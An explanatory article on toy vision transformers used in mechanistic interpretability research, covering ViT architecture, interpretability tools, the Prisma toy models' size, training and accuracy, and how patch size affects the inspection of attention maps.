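# Toy vision transformers for interpretability research: model size, patch size and attention-only designs

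## How vision transformers work and why researchers train small ones

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the design and showed that, given enough training data, it could match the best image classifiers of the time. The smallest model in that paper has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, while a toy ViT has between one and four layers. Researchers train toy ViTs for study rather than practical use, to work out how such a network computes its answers, one component at a time.

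Anyone who trains a toy ViT has to choose the number of layers, the patch size, and whether to leave out the MLP layers, which process each patch separately. These choices affect both how well the model classifies images and how much of it a person can inspect.

### One image, from pixels to class scores

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels. With a patch size of 16, a colour photograph at that resolution yields a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. In general, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so 32-pixel patches would divide the same photograph into only 49.

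Each 16 × 16-pixel patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model puts these in one long list and multiplies it by a learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$ to get the patch's embedding, a vector of fixed length $D$. In ViT-Base, the 12-layer model, $D$ is also 768, but larger patches would not change it. The embedded patch is then a token, meaning one position in a sequence, with a vector attached.

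The model then adds a CLS token to the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. CLS is short for "classification", a convention from the language model BERT. The token starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, then gathers information from the patches.

Attention, the next operation, treats its input as an unordered set, so the model also adds a learned position embedding to every token. In the original design the CLS token gets one too, although Purdue University's *Notebook 4*, a set of teaching notes, has it go without. Write $\mathbf{p}_i$ for the list of numbers in patch $i$, $\mathbf{c}$ for the CLS token's learned vector, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ for the position embedding of token $i$, counting CLS as token 0. The tokens then start out as

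$$\mathbf{x}_0 = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{u}_0, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{E}\,\mathbf{p}_i + \mathbf{u}_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N$$

Before training, nothing in the position embeddings indicates that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. The network has to learn the grid from data. After training, patches that are near each other, or in the same row or column, have similar position embeddings. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position embeddings, accuracy on a test with five labelled examples per class fell from about 64% to 61%, so a ViT can apparently classify many images without information about where each patch lies.

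A stack of blocks now transforms the tokens. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. If $X$ is the table of all the token vectors as they enter a block, the block computes

$$Y = X + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(X))$$
$$X_{\text{next}} = Y + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(Y))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales each token's vector before it enters a layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

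Attn is multi-head self-attention, the only place where tokens exchange information. ViT-Base has 12 attention heads per layer, all working in parallel. From each token a head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of 64. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

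$$\text{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table before the softmax holds the head's attention scores, and the table after it is the head's attention pattern. For each token, the head adds up the value vectors of all the tokens, weighted by the pattern, and another matrix maps the result back to length 768. With 197 tokens, one head's pattern for one image has 197 × 197 = 38,809 entries, and ViT-Base has 144 heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in the lowest layers of a larger ViT, some heads attended across most of the image and others only to nearby patches.

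The MLP layer works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, which passes large positive values almost unchanged and squashes negative ones towards zero, and shrinks the result back to 768. These widths imply roughly 4.7 million weights in each MLP layer and 2.4 million in each attention layer, so removing the MLP layers removes about two thirds of the weights in each block.

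The plus signs in the block's two equations mean that each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, which matters a great deal for interpretability. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

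After the last block, the model normalises the CLS token's vector and passes it to a classification head, usually a single matrix, which produces 1,000 scores called logits, one per class. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. It does not use the final patch vectors.

The model outputs one score for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, the standard training set of about 1.3 million photographs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct class gets the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct class is among the five highest. ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, trained on ImageNet-1k alone, reached 77.91% top-1. The two measures can differ widely. On ObjectNet, a different image test, the largest of the original ViTs scored 61.7% top-1 and 82.1% top-5.

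### The tools of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a network's outputs by its internal computation. Elhage and colleagues compare it to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check whether the description is right. Researchers hope to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

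*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), written with Neel Nanda, presented Prisma, a software library that adapts the usual interpretability tools for language models to ViTs. The simplest of these tools plots a head's attention. In the first layer of an ordinary ViT, Joseph found heads with clearly geometric attention patterns, including one that picks out the corners of the image and one that picks out its edges.

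Such plots can mislead because an attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not how much information it moves. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads in language models often attend to a default token when nothing relevant is present, and that the value vector at that token is small, so a bright spot on the plot may reflect almost no effect.

The *logit lens* applies the classification head to the residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. Joseph did this for every patch and for CLS on a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. At the final layer, the cat patches were labelled cat and the toilet patches toilet, although the model was trained with only one label per image. The animal still got a dog label just before block 9 and first got a cat label just before block 10. Readings from early layers are less reliable because the classification head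 was trained on the last layer's output, and earlier layers may encode the same information along different directions. Joseph suggests trying the tuned lens, which addresses this by training a separate readout for each block.

*Direct logit attribution* splits any class score into the amounts that the embedding, each head and each MLP layer contributed. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, though the scale of the final normalisation must first be fixed. In Joseph's example, the scores for tabby cat and Border collie separated from the score for banana at the eighth layer. The method counts only direct contributions, so it assigns none to a head whose sole effect is to change where some later head attends.

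*Activation patching* tests whether a component affects a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the component's activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Joseph found a single head, head 4 in layer 11, where patching only the CLS token's entry changed the answer from tabby cat to Border collie. Joseph left open whether that head determines the choice between cats and dogs in other images.

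Researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. SAEs are useful where single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Toy language models and the induction head

Mechanistic interpretability began with image models. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda recounts how a group led largely by Chris Olah analyzed the internals of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. They understood one curve-detecting circuit of around 50,000 parameters well enough to write its weights by hand and recover most of the original performance. But InceptionV1 has neither attention heads nor a residual stream, so researchers needed new methods for transformers.

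Elhage and colleagues developed their mathematical framework for transformer circuits on language models with zero, one and two layers and no MLP layers. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers. They left out the MLP layers partly to study attention in isolation and partly because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs. They call this omission "a major weakness of our work".

Each added layer brought a new kind of behaviour. With no layers, the model can only predict the next word from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, each head can also attend to an earlier word and raise the probability of certain continuations. Most heads (10 out of 12 in the model measured) used this to copy earlier words. The analysis also explained some odd mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep …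 at mind", because one matrix determines where it attends and a separate one determines what it writes.

With two layers, heads in the second layer can build on the output of heads in the first, and here the authors found induction heads. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and the model has to continue it. The mechanism takes two steps:

1. A head in the first layer copies into each token some information about the token before it. The word "sat" now has a mark on it that amounts to "preceded by cat".
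2. The induction head, in the second layer, attends from the latest "cat" to any token marked as preceded by "cat". It lands on "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for induction heads as [A][B] … [A] → [B], for any tokens A and B. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. A one-layer model cannot implement this circuit because the second step needs the output of the first.

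Models with far more than two layers also have induction heads. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads form in a short early window, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They rated their evidence that induction heads cause most of this improvement as strong for small attention-only models but only correlational for large models. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* maps the induction heads in about 40 open-source language models.

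Later work narrowed the claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 language models and measured how well the models could still learn a task from ten examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure. Performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, rather than on induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. Induction heads are widespread, but the two-layer models gave an incomplete picture of what larger models rely on.

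In one sense, nobody could completely understand even the smallest models. The language models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a table showing how every token affects every other has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. The algorithm is fully understood, but the model is too large for anyone to hold in their head.

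Nanda later trained and released a family of toy language models for other researchers. The models are named for their design, so attn-only-2l has two attention-only layers and gelu-1l has one layer that includes a GELU MLP.

### What changes when the tokens are patches

A ViT is similar enough to a language model that the tools above also work on it, but some of the reasoning behind the toy language models does not apply.

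GPT-style language models mask the future, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a standard ViT, every patch can attend to every other, which makes it harder to tell which way information flows. The definition of an induction head also no longer applies, because it depends on "before" and "after". Joseph lists as an open question whether vision has any counterpart to induction heads.

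A language model makes a prediction at every token, whereas a ViT makes one prediction per image, from the CLS token. This makes very shallow models simpler to analyze. The model doesn't use the patch vectors after the last layer, so in that layer only the CLS row of each attention pattern can affect the class scores. In a one-layer ViT with 16-pixel patches, that row contains 197 of the 38,809 entries per head. In deeper models, the other rows can also affect the scores in every layer except the last.

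A more awkward difference from language models is that vision transformers have no vocabulary of input tokens. Elhage and colleagues could in principle list the effect of every input token because there were only about 50,000 of them. A 16-pixel patch contains 768 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so there are $256^{768}$ possible patches. Patches also don't have names. Joseph points out that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 ImageNet classes can serve as a vocabulary for the output, but a crude one. In one photograph, for example, the logit lens labelled some children "abaya", a kind of robe.

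Researchers choose the patch size when they train a toy vision transformer, whereas toy language models normally use a ready-made tokeniser. Smaller patches tend to raise accuracy, but they also raise the number of tokens, and the size of every attention pattern grows with the square of that number.

### The case for small vision transformers

Joseph's post came with nine tiny ViTs that Yash Vadi and Praneet Suresh had trained on ImageNet. These models are the vision equivalent of gelu-1l, and their stated purpose was "to better isolate behavior". In a twelve-layer network, a head in layer 2 can influence the answer through any of the ten layers above it, and a later layer may cancel or rework its output. A network with one or two layers has few such routes, so a researcher can hope to check all of them.

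Small models also take much less compute to train. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimated that one of their larger models would take about 30 days to train on a standard eight-core cloud TPU, Google's specialised chip. Few people would repeat that only to test the effect of removing the MLP layers. With toy models, a researcher can train several versions that differ in a single respect and test a hypothesis on them before scaling up. Joseph hoped that newcomers would use the small models to look for recurring circuits, and suggested the heads of a three-layer model with 32-pixel patches as an easy place to start.

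In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda guessed that, other things being equal, additional interpretability work should go to language models rather than image models, because language models seemed more likely to lead to transformative AI. One reader replied to Joseph that the field's main challenge was showing that mechanistic interpretability could do anything useful at all, and that studying new kinds of data would not help with that. Another reader favored work on image models, arguing that an impressive image model is far smaller than a comparably impressive language model, so the smallest toy models are closer in size to the real ones. That reader was thinking mostly of models that generate or reconstruct images, though, and the nine tiny ViTs are classifiers.

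## The Prisma toy models: architecture, training and accuracy

The nine tiny ViTs that came with Prisma all classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yash Vadi trained eight of them, all with 16-pixel patches. At each depth from one to four layers, there is a full model, with both attention and MLP layers, and an attention-only model. Praneet Suresh trained the ninth, a full three-layer model with 32-pixel patches, which make its attention patterns small enough to draw on a screen.

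Joseph, in *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, the README file for the software, lists the accuracy of all nine:

| Layers | Patch size | Prisma's name | Full toy model, top-1 / top-5 | Attention-only model, top-1 / top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | tiny | 16% / 33% | 11% / 25% |
| 2 | 16 | base | 23% / 44% | 16% / 34% |
| 3 | 16 | small | 28% / 51% | 17% / 35% |
| 4 | 16 | medium | 33% / 56% | 17% / 36% |
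| 3 | 32 | tiny | 22% / 42% | none |

Random guessing would score 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5, so even the weakest model has learned a good deal about photographs, though it still gets about eight in nine of them wrong. The strongest, the full model with four layers, gets a third right. Because accuracy is this low, anyone studying how a one-layer model recognises a particular class, such as goldfinches, would first need to check that it can.

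Prisma's size names are confusing because they follow depth, and "base" is smaller than "small". In most papers, ViT-Tiny, ViT-Small and ViT-Base all have 12 layers and differ in width (the length of each token's vector), which is 192, 384 and 768 respectively. Prisma's patch-32 model also has two names. Joseph's README lists it as "tiny", although it has three layers. Suresh (PraneetNeuro) calls it "ViT Small" on its Hugging Face page, *ImageNet-Small-Attention-and-MLP-Patch32*, which fits the naming of the other eight models. The same page gives its accuracy as 21.48% top-1 and 41.79% top-5, so the 22% in the README should be 21%. It is safer to identify all these models by their number of layers.

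### Working out the size of the models

The model cards on Hugging Face list neither the models' width nor their number of parameters. Both can be worked out from the sizes of the saved files, because each parameter is stored as a 32-bit (four-byte) number.

Each file in Prisma-Multimodal's *ImageNet-Tiny-AttentionOnly-Patch16*, the repository for the one-layer attention-only model, takes up 15.5 MB. In Prisma-Multimodal's *ImageNet-Base-AttentionOnly-Patch16*, which has two layers, each file takes up 25 MB. The two models should differ only by one attention layer, so that layer accounts for about 9.5 MB, or 2.4 million parameters. An attention layer consists mainly of four matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output. If the heads together span the full width $D$, each matrix has $D^2$ entries, and

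$$4D^2 \approx 2{,}375{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \approx 771$$

File sizes are rounded, so any width between about 750 and 790 would fit. The obvious candidate is 768, the width of ViT-Base.

With that width, every patch-16 model has the same parameters outside its layers:

- The patch embedding has 768 × 768 weights and 768 biases, or 590,592 parameters.
- The CLS token has 768.
- The position embeddings have 197 × 768, or 151,296.
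- The classification head has 768 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases, or 769,000.

These add up to about 1.51 million. Each attention layer adds 2.36 million, biases included. An MLP layer that expands each token to 3,072 numbers, as in ViT-Base, adds 4.72 million. For a model with $L$ layers, the totals in millions are therefore

$$\text{attention-only: } 1.51 + 2.36L \qquad\qquad \text{full: } 1.51 + 7.08L$$

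| Layers | Attention-only model (millions of parameters) | Full toy model (millions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 29.9 |

The three-layer full model is a good test of these formulas because the width estimate did not use its file size. It should have 22.8 million parameters and take up 91.1 MB. The files in IamYash's *ImageNet-Small-Attention-and-MLP*, Vadi's own repository for that model, take up 91 MB. If the patch-32 model has the same width, it would have slightly more parameters, about 24.4 million, because its patches contain four times as many pixel values and so need a larger embedding matrix.

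The Prisma team has also published the settings for one model. In *Config File Missing*, a user named karreska reported that the one-layer attention-only model would not load because its repository had no configuration file. The team replied with code that sets the width to 768, the head size to 192 and the hidden width of the MLP to 3,072, although this model has no MLP. The width and head size imply four heads, which agrees with the model card. The widths of the other eight models are still inferred from file sizes or, for the patch-32 model, assumed.

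The toy models are therefore shallow but not narrow. Each block of a full toy model has as many weights as a ViT-Base block, so a four-layer toy resembles ViT-Base with eight of its twelve blocks removed.

The toy models have fewer but larger heads than ViT-Base, however. The cards for Prisma-Multimodal's *ImageNet-Tiny-Attention-and-MLP-Patch16* and its attention-only counterpart list four heads in the single layer, and Suresh's card also lists four. ViT-Base has 12 per layer. If the remaining models follow the same pattern, all nine together have 92 heads, fewer than the 144 in one ViT-Base. That leaves a researcher with far fewer attention patterns to look at. But each toy head works with vectors of 192 numbers, compared with 64 in ViT-Base, so it can carry more kinds of information at once and might be harder to describe.

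### Training and checkpoints

Vadi trained the patch-16 models without dropout or layer normalisation to keep them simple. Dropout randomly switches off some activations at each training step, which discourages a network from memorising its training images. It isn't used after training, so leaving it out doesn't change how researchers analyse the finished model.

Leaving out layer normalisation simplifies direct logit attribution. In an ordinary ViT, the final normalisation divides the CLS token's vector by a number that depends on everything the earlier layers have added to it, so one head's effect on a class score depends partly on what all the other heads did. Without normalisation, each class score is a plain sum of contributions plus a constant, and direct logit attribution needs no correction for scale. Suresh's card gives no information on whether the patch-32 model has normalisation.

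The cards for the one-layer models and the patch-32 model give an image size of 224 by 224 pixels and a cross-entropy training objective, which penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability. They omit the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs (complete passes through the training images). They also don't mention augmentation, the random cropping, flipping or recolouring of images that makes a training set more varied. They link to a separate training report for such details. In the README, Joseph asks anyone who uploads a model to document its hyperparameters, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and hardware, but the cards themselves document much less.

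Joseph also asks for frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The toy models do better here, with 20 checkpoints for the one-layer attention-only model, 26 for the two-layer one and 15 for the three-layer full model. Researchers can use them to see when a head acquires its final attention pattern and whether accuracy jumps at the same time. Olsson and colleagues used this kind of evidence to connect induction heads to a sudden improvement in language models.

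It is unclear how far apart the checkpoints are, because the file listings don't explain the numbers in the checkpoints' names. Vadi also trained small ViTs on dSprites, a synthetic dataset of simple shapes, and Prisma's *dSprites base AttentionOnly* explains that the number in those names is how many training samples the model has seen. That can't be true of the ImageNet checkpoints, which are numbered consecutively from 0, because there would be no reason to save a model after each of its first 20 images. The numbers might count epochs, in which case these three models trained for roughly 15 to 26 epochs, whereas researchers commonly train ViTs on ImageNet for 90 to 300.

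There are also several copies of the models. The Hugging Face activity log shows that Vadi uploaded patch-16 models again in February 2025, under the project's account. Their collection had seven items at the time, one fewer than there are models. In Vadi's original repository for the three-layer full model, someone had replaced the checkpoints to fix a loading error. Anyone who publishes results on these models should name the repository and checkpoint they used.

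### What each extra layer adds

The full models improve with every layer. Top-1 accuracy rises from 16% with one layer to 23% with two, 28% with three and 33% with four. Top-5 accuracy rises by 11, seven and five points over the same steps. The README rounds to whole percentages, so each gain could be off by about a point, but neither measure levels off by four layers. The attention-only models barely improve after the second layer.

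The architecture may explain why the one-layer models perform so poorly. In a one-layer model, the CLS token has no information from the image when it enters the only attention layer. Its vector is therefore the same for every image, so each head computes the same query from it and looks for the same features whether the image shows a goldfinch or a fire engine.

The patches have not exchanged any information by then either. A head can score a patch only on that patch's pixels and position, so a beak in one patch cannot make the head favour the yellow feathers in the next. The CLS token receives four weighted averages of these separately processed patches. In the full model, an MLP layer can then transform the mixture, but it cannot get more information from the image.

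A second layer removes both restrictions. The CLS token's query in that layer depends on what it gathered in the first, so the model can attend to different things in different images. Each patch can also gather information about its surroundings before the CLS token attends to it. Induction heads in language models need two layers for a similar reason. Only an analysis of the toy models' weights could establish whether they gain their seven points in this way.

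How many layers a model needs also depends on the task. The dSprites models distinguish three shapes, so guessing would score 33%. Joseph's README lists accuracies of 53.5% with one layer, 99.6% with two and 100% with three for the full dSprites models. A two-layer model can therefore be accurate if the images are simple enough. The dSprites models may differ in width from the ImageNet ones, since the example configuration on their model card has a width of 512 and eight heads.

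Every extra layer also makes a model harder to inspect. At each attention layer, information can either stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the four heads, which makes five options. An attention-only model with $L$ layers therefore has $5^L$ routes from the image to the class scores:

| Layers | Routes through an attention-only toy model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 |
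| 4 | 625 |

ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so the same count, ignoring the MLP layers, gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, routes. One person can look through 25 routes by hand, and a short program can rank 625 by their effect on a class score. For ViT-Base, a researcher has to guess which routes matter before examining any.

The full models are more accurate, but their routes are harder to separate. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the sum of the inputs from all routes, so its output does not divide neatly into one part per route.

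### Twelve-layer models of similar size

The number of weights in a stack of transformer blocks grows with the number of layers times the square of the width. The three-layer full toy is twice as wide as ViT-Small but has a quarter as many layers, so the two models have almost the same number of parameters ($3 \times 768^2 = 12 \times 384^2$). They also need about the same amount of arithmetic per image.

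ViT-Small is far more accurate than the three-layer toy, which gets 28%. DeiT is a widely used recipe for training ViTs on ImageNet-1k alone, with heavy augmentation. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) lists DeiT's top-1 accuracy after 300 epochs as 72.2% for ViT-Tiny, 79.8% for ViT-Small and 81.8% for ViT-Base. In *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022) used a much simpler recipe and reached 76.5% with ViT-Small after 90 epochs and 80.0% after 300.

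Recent baselines for these standard models are no higher. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained ViT-Small to 78.2% and ViT-Base to 78.9%. Shimomura and Hotta (2026), in *Screening Is Effective for Visual Recognition*, got 68.1% from a ViT-Tiny with very little augmentation. Larger and more heavily revised designs have scored higher. The large model in *ViT-5* (2026) reaches 86.0% on 384 by 384 pixel images, again with no training data beyond ImageNet-1k.

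| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only toy | 2 | 768 | 6.2 | 16% | Joseph |
| ViT-Tiny | 12 | 192 | 5.7 | 68.1% | Shimomura and Hotta |
| Full toy | 3 | 768 | 22.8 | 28% | Joseph |
| ViT-Small | 12 | 384 | 22.0 | 78.2% | Byra and colleagues |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 86.6 | 78.9% | Byra and colleagues |

A shortage of parameters cannot be the main reason for the toy models' low accuracy, because ViT-Tiny has fewer parameters than seven of the eight patch-16 toys and still classifies more than twice as many images correctly as the best of them.

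Some interpretability researchers study ViT-Tiny instead of a toy model. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) follows the features of a ViT-Tiny as it trains. It uses this model because it takes little compute to run and because earlier work had found its internal representations similar to those of ViT-Base. The version in the paper has 12 layers with 12 heads each and reaches 72.55% on ImageNet. It suits studies that track features statistically, but tracing a circuit by hand is not much easier than in ViT-Base, because it has as many heads and as many routes between them.

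### How much of the gap is due to depth

Besides having fewer layers than ViT-Small, the toy models have no layer normalisation, and their training may have been short or used little augmentation. These other differences could explain some of the 50-point gap between the three-layer model and ViT-Small.

Beyer and colleagues measured how much a recipe can matter for ViT-Small by undoing their changes to the original ViT training setup. These are their top-1 results:

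| Training setup for ViT-Small | 90 epochs | 150 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All improvements | 76.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Without RandAugment and Mixup | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| CLS token in place of average pooling | 75.0% | 76.9% | 78.2% |
| Learned position embeddings | 75.0% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| Original setup | 66.8% | 67.2% | 67.1% |

RandAugment applies random distortions to each training image, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. With average pooling, the model predicts the class from the mean of all the patch vectors, so it needs no CLS token.

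The best and worst setups differ by 12.9 points after 300 epochs, which is a large difference for one architecture, but even the worst result in the table is almost 39 points above the three-layer toy. Reading the class from a CLS token lowers accuracy by less than two points and makes the last layer of a toy model easier to analyse.

Light augmentation is unlikely to explain the low accuracy. Shimomura and Hotta used only random crops and horizontal flips, and their ViT-Tiny still reached 68.1%. When Beyer and colleagues removed RandAugment and Mixup, accuracy fell by about three points at 90 epochs and about six at 300.

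Short training is harder to rule out. Beyer and colleagues gained 3.5 points of accuracy with all their improvements in place, and almost nothing with the original setup, when they trained for 300 epochs instead of 90. Neither result covers training shorter than 90 epochs, and if the toy models stopped after about 20, they could have lost considerably more accuracy.

The effect of layer normalisation is the most uncertain, because there seems to be no published comparison of the same shallow ViT with and without it. Layer normalisation controls the scale of the activations, which usually makes transformers easier to train, and the standard ViTs in these comparisons all use some form of it.

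The toy models' own results give some reason to think that the recipe lowered their accuracy. If every layer after the fourth added another five points, a twelve-layer toy model would reach 73%, whereas ViT-Base, which has the same width and depth, gets between 79% and 82% with the recipes above. Gains per layer normally shrink as a network gets deeper, so the real figure would probably be lower. This argument is rough because it extends a line through four rounded numbers and assumes that all four models were trained for the same length of time, which their different numbers of checkpoints leave in some doubt.

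The evidence that depth matters is stronger. Dosovitskiy and colleagues scaled the dimensions of a ViT one at a time and found that extra depth helped most and extra width least, with diminishing returns after 16 layers. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) includes a similar experiment, in which accuracy on ImageNet rose from 37.5% with six layers to 42.4% with eight, 51.5% with 16 and 61.8% with 48. These scores are too low for fully trained ViTs of that size, so the test was probably not the standard one, and the scores should not be compared with those of the toy models. The gain per layer still fell with depth, from about 2.5 points between six and eight layers to about 0.2 between 32 and 48. Neither experiment tested networks as shallow as the toy models, but in both an extra layer added more to a shallow network than to a deep one. If the same holds below six layers, each further layer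 removed lowers accuracy more than the one before. The toy models keep the width of ViT-Base and give up most of its depth, which is the worse choice for accuracy.

Byra and colleagues come closest to isolating depth. They trained a ViT with a single block of width 768, applied 12 times in a row. The model has 8.6 million parameters, the same as the one-layer full toy, and it reached 77.9% top-1 accuracy, one point below a ViT-Base with 12 separate blocks under the same training recipe. The toy, which applies its block once, gets 16%. One block's weights are evidently enough for good accuracy if they are applied repeatedly.

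A second experiment by the same group used models of width 384 and always applied 12 blocks in total, while varying how many of the blocks had their own weights:

| Separate blocks | Times each block is applied | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 68.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 72.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 75.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 2 | 78.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 78.2% |

Four separate blocks are enough to come within two points of the standard model. The toy models therefore seem to fall short mainly because they have too few successive processing steps, and only to a lesser extent because they have too few distinct layers.

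Byra and colleagues also read off an answer from the wide single-block model after each step. Accuracy stayed low at first and rose sharply after about six steps. The early readings don't show how accurate a well-trained shallow ViT would be, because the model was trained to answer only after its twelfth step. A model trained to answer after four steps would presumably use those steps differently.

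A model that repeats one block has only 12 heads and one MLP layer to interpret. Byra and colleagues could follow the same neuron through all 12 steps, and the patterns that activated it most changed from simple textures to more structured shapes. But each head can do something different at every step, and information can take as many routes through the model as in ViT-Base. A shallow toy model has fewer routes as well as few parts, but it is less accurate.

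There does not appear to be a published ImageNet ViT of one to four layers trained with a modern recipe. Beyer and colleagues trained ViT-Small for 90 epochs in six and a half hours on a single eight-core TPU machine, and the three-layer full toy needs about as much arithmetic per image. Training it twice with their recipe, once with layer normalisation and once without, would take roughly 13 hours on the same hardware. The normalised model would show how much accuracy three layers can reach, and the difference between the two would show how much accuracy is lost through Vadi's simplification.

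## How patch size decides which attention heads can be inspected

An attention head assigns one weight to every pair of tokens, so the size of its map depends only on how many tokens the image yields. For an image 224 pixels wide and patches of side $P$, the counts are

$$T = \left(\frac{224}{P}\right)^2 + 1 \text{ tokens}, \qquad T^2 \text{ weights per head}$$

The extra 1 is the CLS token. The last column of this table gives the total for a model with three layers of four heads, processing a single image:

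| Patch size | Grid | Tokens | Weights per head | Weights in 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 × 7 | 50 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| 16 | 14 × 14 | 197 | 38,809 | 465,708 |
| 8 | 28 × 28 | 785 | 616,225 | 7,394,700 |

Halving the side of a patch gives about four times as many tokens and about 16 times as many attention weights. The 8-pixel row shows this growth, although none of the Prisma toys has patches of that size.

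Patch size can matter more than depth for inspecting attention heads. A 12-layer ViT with 144 heads and 32-pixel patches produces 360,000 attention weights per image, fewer than a three-layer toy model with 16-pixel patches produces.

### Prisma's head viewer

Prisma includes an interactive JavaScript viewer that draws an attention head as a square of coloured cells, with the flattened image along both axes. The CLS token comes first, followed by the patches from left to right and top to bottom. With 32-pixel patches, the square is 50 cells wide and 50 high. Joseph writes that heads with 16-pixel patches are too large to render easily in JavaScript.

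Drawing the attention maps is probably the bottleneck, since the data is small. The 465,708 attention weights of a three-layer patch-16 toy take up 1.9 MB as 32-bit numbers, less than many photographs. But many interactive charts create a separate page element for each cell. If Prisma's viewer does the same, the browser has to manage 38,809 elements for one head and nearly half a million for the whole model.

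Other software can draw maps of this size. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), published a year before Joseph's post, presents a viewer that shows full 197 × 197 maps from a 12-layer ViT. It uses one pixel for each patch-to-patch weight and widens the CLS row and column to ten pixels to keep them visible, so a whole head fits in a square about 206 pixels wide. Storage was a bigger problem than display. The raw attention weights for 1,000 images took up between 11 and 178 GB, depending on the model. A three-layer patch-16 toy would produce only about 1.9 GB for the same number of images.

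The size limit therefore applies only to one display tool. Prisma can still record every attention weight of a patch-16 head, and methods such as activation patching can use those weights without displaying them.

### Reading a head map

Suppose that each row of the map belongs to the token that attends, called the query, and each column to the token it attends to, called the key. To find where a token lies in the photograph, count the CLS token as 0 and the patches as 1 to 49. Token $t$ then has this position on the 7 × 7 grid, counting grid rows and grid columns from 0:

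$$\text{grid row} = \left\lfloor \frac{t-1}{7} \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{grid column} = (t-1) \bmod 7$$

Subtracting one from the token number and dividing by seven gives the patch's position. The quotient is the grid row and the remainder is the grid column, both counted from zero. For token 25, 24 divided by 7 is 3 with remainder 3, so the patch is in row 3, column 3, at the centre of the image.

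A head that makes every patch attend to all the patches in its own grid column produces diagonal stripes on the map, seven cells apart. Row 25 of the map is bright at tokens 4, 11, 18, 25, 32, 39 and 46, which are seven apart because moving down one patch in the photograph means moving seven places along the list. Row 26 belongs to the next patch to the right and is bright at tokens 5, 12, 19, 26, 33, 40 and 47. The stripes are diagonal because each bright cell moves one place to the right for each step down the map.

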